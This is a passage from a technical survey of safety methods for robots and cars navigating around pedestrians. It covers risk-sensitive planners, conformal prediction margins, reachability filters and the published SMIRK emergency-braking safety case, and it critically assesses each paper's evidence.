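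The comparison planners were weak. A simplified version of DWA, a standard method that compares short candidate motions, collided in all 60 runs. On DynaBARN, a public simulation benchmark, the maintained version of DWA succeeded in 97% of runs, while RCSP succeeded in 80%. RCSP took about half a second per decision in the bottleneck tests, long enough for a robot moving at 1 m/s to travel half a metre. Han and Zhu tested RCSP only in simulation and present it as a way to supplement existing planners, not replace them.

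### DiffCVaR: learning how cautious to be

Planners that use CVaR often fix the tail fraction in advance. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to choose this fraction for each nearby obstacle, along with an extra safety margin and a preferred motion. A safety layer then finds the permitted motion closest to the preferred one. The layer is differentiable, meaning that it is possible to calculate how a small change in the network's outputs would change the final motion, so the network is trained with the layer in place.

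The layer's rule allows the robot to approach an obstacle only slowly when the two are close. Since the obstacle's motion is uncertain, the amount by which the robot satisfies the rule is uncertain too. The layer requires

mean − c × standard deviation ≥ 0

with c depending on the tail fraction. For a fraction of 0.5, c is 0.8, for 0.1 it is 1.75 and for 0.01 it is 2.67. A smaller fraction therefore makes the robot keep more in reserve. The rule has to hold separately for an obstacle that continues forward, one that swerves left and one that swerves right.

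The test had 20 moving obstacles, which didn't cooperate with the robot, in a 12 m square. Each method had 500 episodes.

| Method | Success (%) | Collision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter that ignores uncertainty | 57.0 | 43.0 |
| CVaR filter with a fixed tail fraction | 54.6 | 45.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 58.2 | 41.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, CVaR filter added afterward | 65.0 | 35.0 |
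| BarrierNet (trained with a filter that ignores uncertainty) | 83.2 | 16.2 |
| DiffCVaR | 97.0 | 2.6 |

With CVaR, the fixed filter collided slightly more often than the filter that ignored uncertainty. Training with the safety layer in place made a much larger difference. In a separate comparison, DiffCVaR's network collided in 14.4% of episodes when both the tail fraction and the margin were fixed. Learning only the tail fraction lowered this to 14.0%, learning only the margin lowered it to 7.6%, and learning both lowered it to 2.6%.

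The paper gives DiffCVaR's average travel time as 6.9 s in one table and 14.4 s in another, although the success and collision rates are the same in both. If the longer time is right, the robot took more than twice as long as the same kind of network without the safety layer, and some of its safety came from waiting or taking detours.

Wang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability of staying safe. With their settings, the limit is about 80% for each 0.1 s step. Over the 69 steps of a 6.9 s run, it falls to 0.8⁶⁹, or about two in ten million, so the guarantee can hold even when a collision is almost certain. The layer can also relax its rule when no permitted motion exists. The evidence for the planner is therefore the test result, a collision rate of 2.6%, which is still about one collision in every 38 crossings.

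### DRIP: a clearance forecast for each path

DRIP, a planner by Pulicken and colleagues, estimates the risk of each candidate path without tracking anyone. For each of 20 points along the next 2 s of a path, a network predicts the mean and spread of the clearance. The planner draws random clearances from these predictions, keeps the smallest in each draw and records how far it falls short of a required buffer. The network is trained on examples of safe and unsafe paths, so it learns a spread that helps distinguish them.

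DRIP then scores the shortfalls by a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares them with an ideal path that never enters the buffer. If a fraction p of the draws fall short by a distance h and the rest don't fall short at all, the published formula reduces to

risk = 2p² × (1 − e^(−h/λ))

where λ is a scale that the network chooses for each path. For the same h and λ, a 10% chance of a shortfall scores 100 times as high as a 1% chance. An average would score it only ten times as high. DRIP therefore gives rare shortfalls even less weight than an average does, which is the opposite of what CVaR is for.

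In the simulated lobby with 45 pedestrians, DRIP succeeded in 85% of runs; DRL-VO, a learned planner that received the pedestrians' positions and velocities, in 82%; SCOPE, which also forecasts occupied space, in 78%; and DWA in 74%. With 100 runs each, none of these gaps is clearly more than chance. When the lidar distances included added random errors of about 5 cm, DRIP succeeded in 86% of 50 runs and SCOPE in 64%, which is stronger evidence of a real difference. On two real robots indoors, DRIP completed 17 of 20 trials, consistent with a true success rate from 62% to 97%.

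### Imagined futures and real encounters

All of these planners take their worst cases from a model's predictions. RCSP averages the worst of the futures that its own list of motions can produce, and Han and Zhu state that their error limit applies only to that model. In DiffCVaR's tests, the planner received each obstacle's exact probability of swerving from the simulator. OQ-SAC's predictions also discount later costs, so a violation 300 steps ahead counts for only 5% of its true cost.

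In the Tempe crash, none of the forecasts by Uber's software put the woman in the car's lane until 1.5 s before impact. Before then, averaging the worst 10% of them, or the worst 1%, would have revealed no danger.

Planning for bad outcomes can still give some protection against a wrong model. In *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, Patel and Ruszczyński (2026) trained a simulated underwater robot to collect and deliver data. At each training step, a cautious version drew two possible next states and learned from the worse one. In testing, the cautious and ordinary versions faced a 10% chance of destruction at every step, a risk that training had represented only roughly. The cautious version scored an average of 51.7 over 300 environments, compared with 38.0 for the ordinary version. With no destruction, it scored slightly lower, 220 compared with 229. The gain under risk of destruction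 is modest relative to the standard errors, which are at least 13 for each average.

The theory behind this result is that minimising such a risk measure is equivalent to minimising the mean loss under the worst of a set of alternative models. But those models differ only in how likely they make each future. If a simulator never produces a pedestrian who turns back halfway across the road, training won't prepare the planner for one, whatever the tail fraction.

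An operator can check a planner's worst-case predictions against real encounters. Before each encounter, the planner would record a clearance with a predicted 1% chance that the real clearance will be smaller, and the operator would count how often it was. Some planners also use past forecast errors to set a margin that should cover a stated share of future errors.

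## Safety margins computed from past forecast errors

Conformal prediction turns a record of forecast errors into a safety margin. A crowd-navigation planner would use it in three steps:

1. Run the forecaster on recorded encounters that played no part in its training. For each encounter, note the largest distance between the person's predicted and actual positions.
2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take a high quantile as the margin.
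3. When planning, stay at least that far from every forecast position, on top of the space the two bodies take up.

Suppose there are 999 calibration encounters, and the operator allows the error to exceed the margin in up to 1% of new ones. The margin is then the 990th smallest error, because (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990. If that error is 0.8 m, and the robot and the person each have a radius of 0.3 m, the robot's centre must stay at least 1.4 m from the forecast position of the person's centre.

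If the new encounter is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, and so within the margin. This works for any forecaster and any pattern of errors, because a poor forecaster gets a larger margin. A new street or a faster robot can break exchangeability.

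The 99% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With one set of 999 encounters, the true share of errors beyond the margin would usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

Very small allowances require a lot of data, as zero-failure bounds do. With 999 encounters, the smallest possible allowance is one in 1,000, and the margin is then the largest error on record. An allowance of one in a million requires 999,999 encounters.

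### Margins that adjust to each person

The method above fixes the margin in advance, while adaptive versions change it as the robot moves. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave each pedestrian a separate margin for each of the next five time steps. A margin grows when the person ends up outside it (a miss) and shrinks when they stay inside. With the paper's allowed miss rate of 10% and the slowest of its three adjustment speeds, a miss adds 4.5 cm and a correct forecast removes 0.5 cm, so the margin settles where about one forecast in ten misses.

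The researchers gave these margins to a learned policy as an input and penalised it during training for entering them. They tested it in a simulated 12 m square with 20 people who ignored the robot, then changed the crowd in one of three ways: a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 m/s, the pedestrians followed a different avoidance formula, or they walked in tight groups. Each policy had 1,250 test runs. Intrusion is the share of time the robot spent in places where people were about to walk.

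| Crowd | Collisions, no margins (%) | Collisions, margins as input only (%) | Collisions, margins and penalty (%) | Intrusion, no margins (%) | Intrusion, margins and penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 7.3 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 10.6 | 2.7 |
| Some people rushing | 25.8 | 23.0 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 6.8 |
| Different formula | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| Groups | 28.9 | 16.9 | 5.7 | 20.2 | 3.6 |

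The full method had the fewest collisions in every crowd, but it still collided in 12.8% of runs when some people were rushing. The penalty seems to have mattered more than the margins alone. No version combined the penalty with a fixed margin, so the results can't show how much the conformal calculation contributed. Replacing the neural network's forecasts with constant-velocity ones made little difference, with a collision rate of 3.7% in the familiar crowd and again 12.8% with people rushing.

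Much of the improvement in the familiar crowd came from taking longer. Successful trips took 17.5 s with the full method and 12.9 s without margins. When the researchers relaxed the limit on intrusions until trips took 13.0 s, the collision rate rose to 6.2%, close to the 7.3% without margins. That comparison used only one training seed, and the researchers didn't repeat it with rushing or grouped pedestrians, where the gap in collision rates was wider.

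### CoCoNav: checking the plan before moving

Large margins can leave a robot with no path that satisfies them. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) first treats the margins as penalties, so that the planner always finds a path, and then checks that path against the full margins. If the path fails, the robot checks a list of alternatives, such as holding still or slowing down. If none passes, it brakes and logs that it had no certified action.

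CoCoNav sets one margin from the combined forecast error for everyone in view, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. If 12 forecasts each miss by 0.3 m, the combined error is 1.04 m, and a margin that covers it adds 1.04 m of space around each person. This protects the robot if any one of the 12 strays from the forecast, but the margin grows with the number of people in view.

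The simulated tests covered three patterns of crowd flow with 4, 8 or 12 people, with ten runs of each combination. The robot reached its goal in time in 83 of the 90 runs and collided in two. Two collisions in 90 runs are consistent with a collision rate of up to 7%. ACP-MPC, a planner that uses conformal margins as hard limits, seldom collided, but it never reached the goal in time when eight people were walking toward it.

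With eight people walking in all directions, CoCoNav had a 100% success rate and a 10% collision rate, because a run with a collision could still count as a success. In a second test described the same way, its collision rate was 20%, so ten runs are too few to give a reliable rate. Guo and colleagues also put the system on a four-legged robot, but they don't report the number of trials or collisions.

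They prove a limit on the share of time steps in which the robot is closer to someone than the required clearance:

share too close ≤ allowance + settling term + share with a missed person + share with no certified action

The settling term covers the time the margins take to adjust. It is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion only halves it. At 50 steps a second, a trillion steps would take more than 600 years.

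### Error-tightened control: margins from the last 20 errors

Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation*, use a simpler formula with model predictive control, which plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The planner looks back at the last 20 errors in its predicted gap to an obstacle and sets

margin = √(mean squared error ÷ allowance)

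If 20 past forecast errors were each 0.1 m and 5% of errors are allowed to exceed the margin, the margin is 0.45 m. If the true mean squared error were known, Markov's inequality would guarantee that at most 5% of errors exceeded the margin. The researchers estimate that mean from only 20 errors, so they don't claim this guarantee.

In 300 pairs of simulations, a robot passed a cube moving at about 0.3 m/s with random disturbances. Both runs in a pair had the same disturbances, but only one used the safety margin.

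| Result | With margin | Without margin |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with contact | 4 | 30 |
| Runs counted as reaching the goal | 300 | 300 |
| Average time (s) | 23.0 | 22.3 |
| Average minimum clearance (m) | 1.24 | 0.99 |

In 27 pairs, only the run without the margin had contact, and in one pair only the run with it did. This is strong evidence that the margin reduced contact, though it added 0.7 s. The success rate would not have shown this difference. But the obstacle was a cube, which cannot react or decide to change course as a pedestrian can, and four contacts in 300 runs is still compatible with a true contact rate of about 3%.

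The researchers also compared ways of setting the margin on recorded runs, with a 5% allowance.

| Margin | Average size (m) | Errors beyond it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Febbraro and colleagues' formula | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| Fixed, from 50 earlier runs | 0.21 | 5.4 |
| Quantile of the last 20 errors | 0.21 | 10.0 |
| Bell curve fitted to the last 20 errors | 0.18 | 12.7 |

The fixed margin is the closest to standard conformal prediction. It came near the 5% target, as expected when calibration and test runs come from the same simulator. The quantile of 20 errors missed the target because 20 errors are too few. If the method used the 19th smallest error, a new error would exceed it 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time.

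A separate test measured intrusions into personal space. The robot crossed simulated crowds of 4, 8 or 16 people, 60 times in each of two settings. In the first, the planner recognised people and kept out of an oval zone that extended farther in front of them than behind. In the second, it treated them as ordinary obstacles. The robot overlapped someone's zone 2.11% of the time in the first setting and 22.84% in the second. Both settings used error margins, so the difference came from how the planner treated people. The difference is unsurprising, because the score used the same zone that the first setting was designed to avoid. Even in the first setting, the robot entered someone's zone in 32 of the 60 runs, and the paper doesn't report contacts for this test.

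### Bad moments inside a good average

A margin that covers 99% of encounters can fail much more often in the difficult ones. Suppose 5% of encounters involve someone who turns suddenly. If the margin always covers the other 95% and misses one sudden turn in five, the overall miss rate is 1%. The operator could calibrate a separate margin for sudden turns, but the 999 encounters would include only about 50 of them, too few to support an allowed miss rate below about 2%.

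A safety margin also covers everyone in a crowd less often than it covers any one person. Yao and colleagues measured coverage of 90% to 92% for individual forecasts. If five people are nearby and the forecast errors are independent, a 90% margin covers all five only 59% of the time.

Using the same margin in every direction also wastes space. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that forecast errors in an unfamiliar crowd can be larger in some directions than in others, and replaces circular margins with elliptical ones. If errors reach 0.8 m along a person's path but only 0.3 m to the side, the ellipse covers 0.75 m² and the circle 2.0 m².

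Misses also cluster in time. In the cube simulations, the margin failed for about 1% of forecasts overall. Each run began with steady motion, so the recent errors were small. When the disturbances started, the error in the 1.6 s forecast exceeded the margin in all 299 runs that the researchers could check. A pedestrian who walks steadily and then turns into the robot's path would cause the same problem.

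Yao and colleagues show a similar delay when a person first comes into view. The forecaster has little history then, and the margin starts at a preset 0.1 to 0.5 m. If someone steps out from behind a van, the encounter may be over before the margin adjusts.

CoCoNav's limit also allows clustering because it applies to the share of time over a long run. A 1% limit permits 36 seconds per hour, and all 36 could fall in one encounter.

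### People who react to the robot

Exchangeability can fail even if the street and the people stay the same. The calibration errors were measured while people were responding to the robot's old behaviour. A new margin changes how the robot moves, which changes how people move around it.

In an extreme test, Yao and colleagues trained their full method, with its margins and penalty, among simulated people who avoided the robot. The robot collided in 0.9% of tests with such people but in 49.5% of tests with people who ignored it. When the same method was trained among people who ignored the robot, it collided in 2.9% of tests with such people and in only 0.1% of tests with people who avoided it. The first policy had probably learned to keep its intrusions low by relying on people to move. Its margins kept adjusting throughout, but this did little to prevent collisions with people who ignored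 it.

An adaptive margin can also be too large. If a pedestrian steps aside for the robot when it had forecast that she would walk straight on, the forecast error widens the margin even though she has made more room. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) therefore estimates how strongly each person is reacting to the robot and uses this to adjust a cautious base policy. This should reduce needless waiting, but a wrong estimate could make the robot less cautious around someone who hasn't noticed it.

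### People without a margin

A robot puts no safety margin around a person it hasn't detected. It also records no forecast error for that person, so the calibration data come from the people who were easiest to track.

On their real robot, Yao and colleagues kept only tracks with valid detections more than 90% of the time, to filter out false alarms. A person half hidden behind others and detected only 80% of the time would therefore have no forecast and no safety margin. The researchers list missed detections among the method's limitations.

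CoCoNav's limit at least includes a term for missed people. If the robot misses someone relevant in 2% of time steps, the limit rises by two percentage points. But the robot can't measure this term from its own log, so measuring it requires an independent camera or a human reviewer, as near-miss estimates do. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration also ignores errors in people's measured positions.

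### How small risks add up

In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) looked at the failure probabilities that planners with probabilistic safety guarantees allow, and the smallest they found was 0.001 per plan. If each plan covers ten seconds and fails with that probability, a robot will fail once every 10,000 seconds on average, or about every 2.8 hours. If the plans are also independent, it has about a 6% chance of getting through an eight-hour day without a failure.

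When failure means only that a person leaves the margin, most failures will be harmless, because the person may move away or the robot may replan in time. But if one in 100 failures led to contact, the robot would touch someone about every 280 hours.

Cheng and colleagues estimate that human drivers fail less than once in ten million ten-second periods, and they argue that automated cars need a limit of one in 100 million. That limit allows one failure per 32 years of continuous driving. A slow, light robot could probably justify a looser limit, since its collisions do less harm, but not one as loose as 0.001.

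The researchers used drone recordings of traffic on German highways to test whether learned forecasts could support such small probabilities. They made the task easier than it would be in practice by telling the models which lane each vehicle was heading for and testing them only on situations similar to the training data. Bell-curve models were reasonably accurate down to a probability of about 0.01. Below that, they were often wrong by orders of magnitude, because drivers occasionally swerve in ways that a bell curve treats as almost impossible.

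Bounds based on quantiles avoid that assumption but need far more data. The data needed grew in inverse proportion to the failure probability, so reaching a probability of one in 100 million would take trillions of kilometres of driving. For comparison, cars and trucks in the United States drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018. The projection extends well beyond the tested range, but learning theory gives a minimum data requirement that grows at least as fast. Conformal prediction has the same limit.

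Cheng and colleagues accept that no single sensor on a robot has to be this reliable if several independent ones protect against the same failure, but they do not accept this argument for forecasts of human behaviour. They suggest relying instead on rules that people can be trusted to follow, such as not pretending to give way and then speeding up. But people do break rules. In Tempe, for example, Uber's software had no predicted goal for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk.

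### A filter that overrides unsafe commands

A safety filter takes a command from any planner and, if the command is unsafe, replaces it with the nearest safe one. *CN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) bases its filter on reachability, which concerns what a person could do rather than how often people do it. Before deployment, a computer solves a game between the robot and one moving obstacle. The obstacle tries to cause a collision and the robot tries to avoid one, both within assumed limits on their motion. The result for each starting position is the minimum clearance the robot can maintain whatever the obstacle does within those limits. If it is zero or less, the obstacle can force a collision.

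Looking up these results for every possible position would take too much memory, so a neural network learns them in the form

safety value = present clearance − learned correction

With a clearance of 1.5 m and a correction of 0.9 m, the safety value is 0.6 m. Like DiffCVaR's safety layer, the filter lets this value fall only slowly when it is near zero. For example, it might let the value fall at up to 0.6 m/s when it is 0.6 m, but only 0.1 m/s when it is 0.1 m. With several people nearby, the filter combines their values into one that is slightly below the smallest.

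The network's correction can never be negative, so the filter can't classify contact as safe, however poorly the network is trained. But if the correction is too small, the filter can still approve a position from which the robot can't stop in time. Combining values that each assume one person can also miss danger, because a robot that could avoid either of two people alone may be trapped between them. The filter accounts only for detected people, and a newly detected one can make the robot's current position unsafe immediately.

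In simulations with pedestrians who didn't avoid the robot, Derajić and colleagues report success rates up to 18% higher than the strongest comparison method.

Evidence from real robots is more limited. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes a related planner that uses learned reachability to check where each plan ends instead of overriding commands. The planner completed all ten of its hardware trials, while the best comparison planner completed seven. If the two were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 21% of the time.

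With no failures in ten trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. The planner also assumes that people move at a constant velocity. It replans 20 times a second, but Derajić notes that this doesn't limit how wrong the forecast can be between updates.

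## A published safety case for pedestrian emergency braking

A safety case has to combine many pieces of evidence, such as a margin, a filter or a run of ten clean trials, into one argument. Companies such as Waymo have described how they build theirs, but complete published cases, with all the evidence attached, are rare. One exception is the case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the whole argument for its learned component, along with the code, images and test results. The detector is dated now, but outsiders can still check the numbers.

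The project followed AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages, each with its own claim, and calls for 34 documents, data sets and other artefacts. The table lists the main ones for SMIRK.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Main artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
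| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it | Hazard workshop with all partners | System description, operating conditions |
| 2. Requirements | The component's requirements correctly express the car's | Formal inspection of the requirements | Requirements list, inspection results |
| 3. Data | The data are sufficient for training and testing | Automated and manual checks | Data requirements, three data sets |
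| 4. Model | The network and its settings suit the task | Developers' own tests | Trained model, development log |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on unused data | Tests by a separate team | Verification log and results |
| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold in the car | Simulated drives | Test scenarios, log of known errors |

### Scope and requirements

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object's time to collision falls below 4 s, the software sends the latest camera image to a neural network, which draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. A second network, the monitor, then checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. A few hand-written rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes at full force.

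The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane asphalt roads through green fields, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The hazard workshop found that the car might fail to detect a pedestrian, or might brake hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the researchers call ghost braking. They rated failing to detect a pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. A driver has almost no chance to counteract ghost braking.

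In stage 2, the researchers turned these hazards into numerical limits, such as missing a pedestrian within 50 m in no more than 7% of images. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements separately, then met to compare their findings. The overlap gave an estimate of how many faults remained. For example, if one reviewer finds ten faults, another finds eight, and four are the same, they have found 14 faults out of a total of probably about 20, so about six remain.

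This kind of inspection can find unclear or missing requirements, but it can't show that 7% is safe enough. The researchers took their limits from earlier work on pedestrian detectors and, in one case, from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked that the limits worked for SMIRK but did not derive them from an acceptable rate of collisions.

### Data and model

The researchers ran each of the simulator's eight human figures through the same 616 scenarios. The figures crossed the road or walked along it at different speeds, angles and distances while the car stood still. Five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, represented objects that should not trigger braking.

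The researchers trained the detector on three figures: a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business casual. They used two others for internal tests and kept a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker for verification. Splitting the data by figure is a strength because it tests the detector on figures that were not in the training data. A random split of images would have put near-copies of the training images in the test set.

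The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because it learned from images of pedestrians, it should reconstruct other objects poorly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, the monitor rejects the detection and keeps rejecting that object, regardless of how it looks in later images. The monitor doesn't check objects less than 10 m away, because it proved unreliable at close range.

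The monitor runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so it can only prevent braking. It reduces ghost braking but can't help a pedestrian the detector has missed.

### Verification

Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model led the verification, using 208,884 images. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the area they covered together. The table gives the results for four requirements as percentages.

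| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found, within 80 m | At least 93 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | At most 7 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1 or 3 | 0.13 | 2.3 |

The detector alone had too many false positives to meet the third limit, so it needed the monitor. But the monitor also raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 0.18% to 3.2%. In the internal tests, the increase had been only from 0.28% to 0.31%.

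The last row has two limits because the paper gives two versions of the requirement. The requirements section allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, while the results table allows up to 3%. With the monitor, SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which is within the 3% limit but over the 1% limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that it met every requirement.

They also published results for selected groups of images, called slices. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows the percentage of pedestrian images in which the software missed the person.

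| Slice | Pedestrian images | Missed by detector alone (%) | Missed with monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distances | 202,712 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Under 50 m | 86,856 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Running | 56,846 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Walking | 145,866 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| At the edge of the image | 1,031 | 16.0 | 21.9 |
| Men | 67,609 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Women | 67,569 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Children | 67,534 | 6.1 | 6.4 |

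Only 0.5% of the pedestrian images showed a person at the edge, so the high miss rate there hardly affects the average. The detector alone missed the person in 165 of these images. It also missed 165 within 50 m, so these are probably the same images. A person at the edge of the image may be just stepping into view, when early detection matters most. The researchers list this weakness in their log of known errors.

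The researchers checked the results for children separately and found that they met the limits, with 0.81% of children missed within 50 m. Across all distances, the figures for children are the worst of the three types of people, but nearly all the missed children were more than 80 m away, outside the required range.

### The construction worker

The construction worker was the only adult man in the verification data. Turning on the monitor raised the number of images in which the software missed him from 54 to 2,600. That increase accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses the monitor caused, all of which were within 50 m. The software's miss rate for him within 50 m comes to about 9%, above the 7% limit. The average was 3.2% because the software missed the businesswoman and the child less often.

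The paper's text doesn't mention this result, although it is probably the most important one in the tables. The monitor is meant to reject unfamiliar objects, but nobody like the construction worker appeared in its training data, so it rejected him. Koopman describes a similar gap in the training data of a perception system that had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing.

The researchers set the monitor's threshold using cylinders, then tested it on other simple shapes. It rejected all of them, which shows that it can distinguish a cube or a pyramid from a person, but not how it would treat a deer, a road sign or a person carrying a ladder.

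When SMIRK's monitor rejects an object as unfamiliar, the car doesn't brake and leaves the decision to the driver. A sidewalk robot has no driver, but it can usually stop without much danger to anyone behind it, so its monitor should probably make it stop for unfamiliar objects rather than ignore them.

### Deployment

For stage 6, the researchers listed 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle, and chose 25 that together included every pair of values. They ran these scenarios in the simulator, along with 13 involving simple shapes, then ran all 38 again with their numerical values changed by up to 10%.

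SMIRK started braking in every run with a pedestrian and never braked for a shape. The 50 pedestrian runs were not independent random draws from the design domain, but even if they had been, the upper limit on the rate at which SMIRK fails to brake would be about 6%. Eight of those runs involved the construction worker. If the monitor prevented braking in 9% of encounters with him, SMIRK would still have about a 47% chance of passing all eight.

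In two of the original 25 scenarios, the car hit the pedestrian. Both runs counted as passes because the test only required the car to start braking. In one, the pedestrian started 15 m away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran toward the car from 20 m away and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s. The gap would have taken about a second to close, and hard braking should have reduced the speed by several metres per second in that time. The paper doesn't explain why the car barely slowed.

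### One hazard from the car to the detector and back

AMLAS makes it possible to trace the hazard of a missed pedestrian through the argument:

1. The hazard is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. The researchers rate its severity as very high.
2. The car must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar gives a time to collision below 4 s.
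4. The component may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 m.
5. In verification, it missed them in 2,927 of 92,592 images, or 3.2%.
6. In simulated drives, the car braked in all 25 original scenarios with a pedestrian and in their 25 variations.

The argument first allows for rare failures between steps 3 and 4, where the requirement changes from "all valid scenarios" to 93% of images. It includes no estimate of how often a system that meets the 7% limit would fail to brake.

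The risk from a 7% miss rate per image depends on how the misses are distributed. At 70 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 27 m. If the pedestrian is 50 m away, the car can travel another 23 m before it has to brake. This takes 1.2 s, during which the detector processes about 12 images. If each image has an independent 7% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all 12 is about one in 70 trillion. But a detector that misses the same one in 14 pedestrians in every image, and always detects the rest, also has a miss rate of about 7%.

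SMIRK's misses came in clusters. It missed pedestrians in 2.0% of the relevant images within 80 m. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more misses, but 2.3% did. The limit on sequences is a better safeguard than the limit on single images, but even at 1% it allows the detector to miss one person in 100 completely.

Because the monitor never reconsiders a rejected object, one bad image can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter, which makes per-image results even less informative. A safety case should give the share of encounters in which the car didn't brake in time. SMIRK's data could provide this for each figure's 616 scenarios.

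### Simulated data and untested assumptions

The roughly 200,000 verification images don't vary much. They come from 1,848 pedestrian scenarios that use only three human figures, and little in the background changes except the clouds. The effective sample size for testing whether the monitor accepts people it hasn't seen before is therefore closer to three than to 200,000, and one of the three figures exceeded the limit.

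The test images also came from the same simulator as the training images. AMLAS calls for evidence that the test platform represents the real operating platform, which was easy to provide because SMIRK operates only in that simulator. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a real car would need different arguments about data and deployment. They also gave every simulated pedestrian the same radar signature and note that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

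RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, says on its project page, *SMIRK*, that nobody should use the software in a real vehicle. The project also assumed, without trying to show it, that the rest of the car met ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by malfunctions. These limits are reasonable for a research project, but they mean that the safety case covers one component in a hypothetical car.

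### From a detector to a whole machine

A safety case like this one would not cover most of what went wrong in Tempe, such as the discarded position history and the delayed braking. A safety case for a whole navigating machine must also cover forecasting, planning, braking, maps, staff and what the machine does after a collision.

The University of York has a companion method for this, called SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). It starts with the whole system and its surroundings, then works through hazardous situations, design, failures and verification. It also covers what the system will do if it leaves its intended operating conditions. An AMLAS argument can then support the claims about each learned component.

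Several standards cover parts of the same problem:

- ISO 21448, the standard for hazards without a malfunction, appeared in full in 2022. SMIRK's developers used a 2019 preliminary version.
- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including the data used for training and testing. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full ISO standard.
- UL 4600 applies to autonomous products more generally, and its third edition appeared in 2023. It requires a safety case and lists what the case must address, but it doesn't set an acceptable collision rate.

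The two ISO documents cover road vehicles, while sidewalk and service robots have separate standards. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from ISO 21448 in which a detector ignores a person on a skateboard because they are moving faster than the pedestrians in the training data. SMIRK's data had no skateboarders, so its tests couldn't have found this failure.

### Checking the claims in service

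Claims in a safety case that were true at launch can become false as streets, people and software change. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a particular claim. Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024), a slide deck from a company that works on safety for autonomous machines, explains that crossing the threshold puts that claim in doubt. Indicators can cover technical functions, such as perception and planning, or the organisation, such as whether staff follow safety procedures.

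Suppose a robot's safety case claims that its monitor rejects at most 1% of pedestrians. Reviewers watch video of 500 randomly chosen encounters, where a 1% rate would produce about five rejections. If they find 15, the claim is almost certainly false, because a 1% rate would produce that many in only about one in 4,500 such reviews. The operator can then act before the robot hits anyone. In Tempe, measuring how long vehicle operators looked away from the road could have given a similar warning, if supervisors had checked the footage.

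Edge Case Research also proposes using such measurements to estimate the probability of a hazard with a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that lead to it. If a collision requires two independent failures, the tree multiplies their probabilities. For example, if the car fails to brake for 3% of pedestrians and the driver is looking away 10% of the time, both happen in 0.3% of encounters. The true figure could be much higher, because low sun can affect the camera and the driver together, and drivers who trust the system may look away more often. The company acknowledges that the method depends on the quality of the tree and can leave out unknown causes.

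Indicators work best for failures that happen often enough to be counted. An indicator based on collisions might not reach its threshold until several people had been hurt, so an operator also needs indicators for the steps that lead to a collision.

### Critics of safety cases

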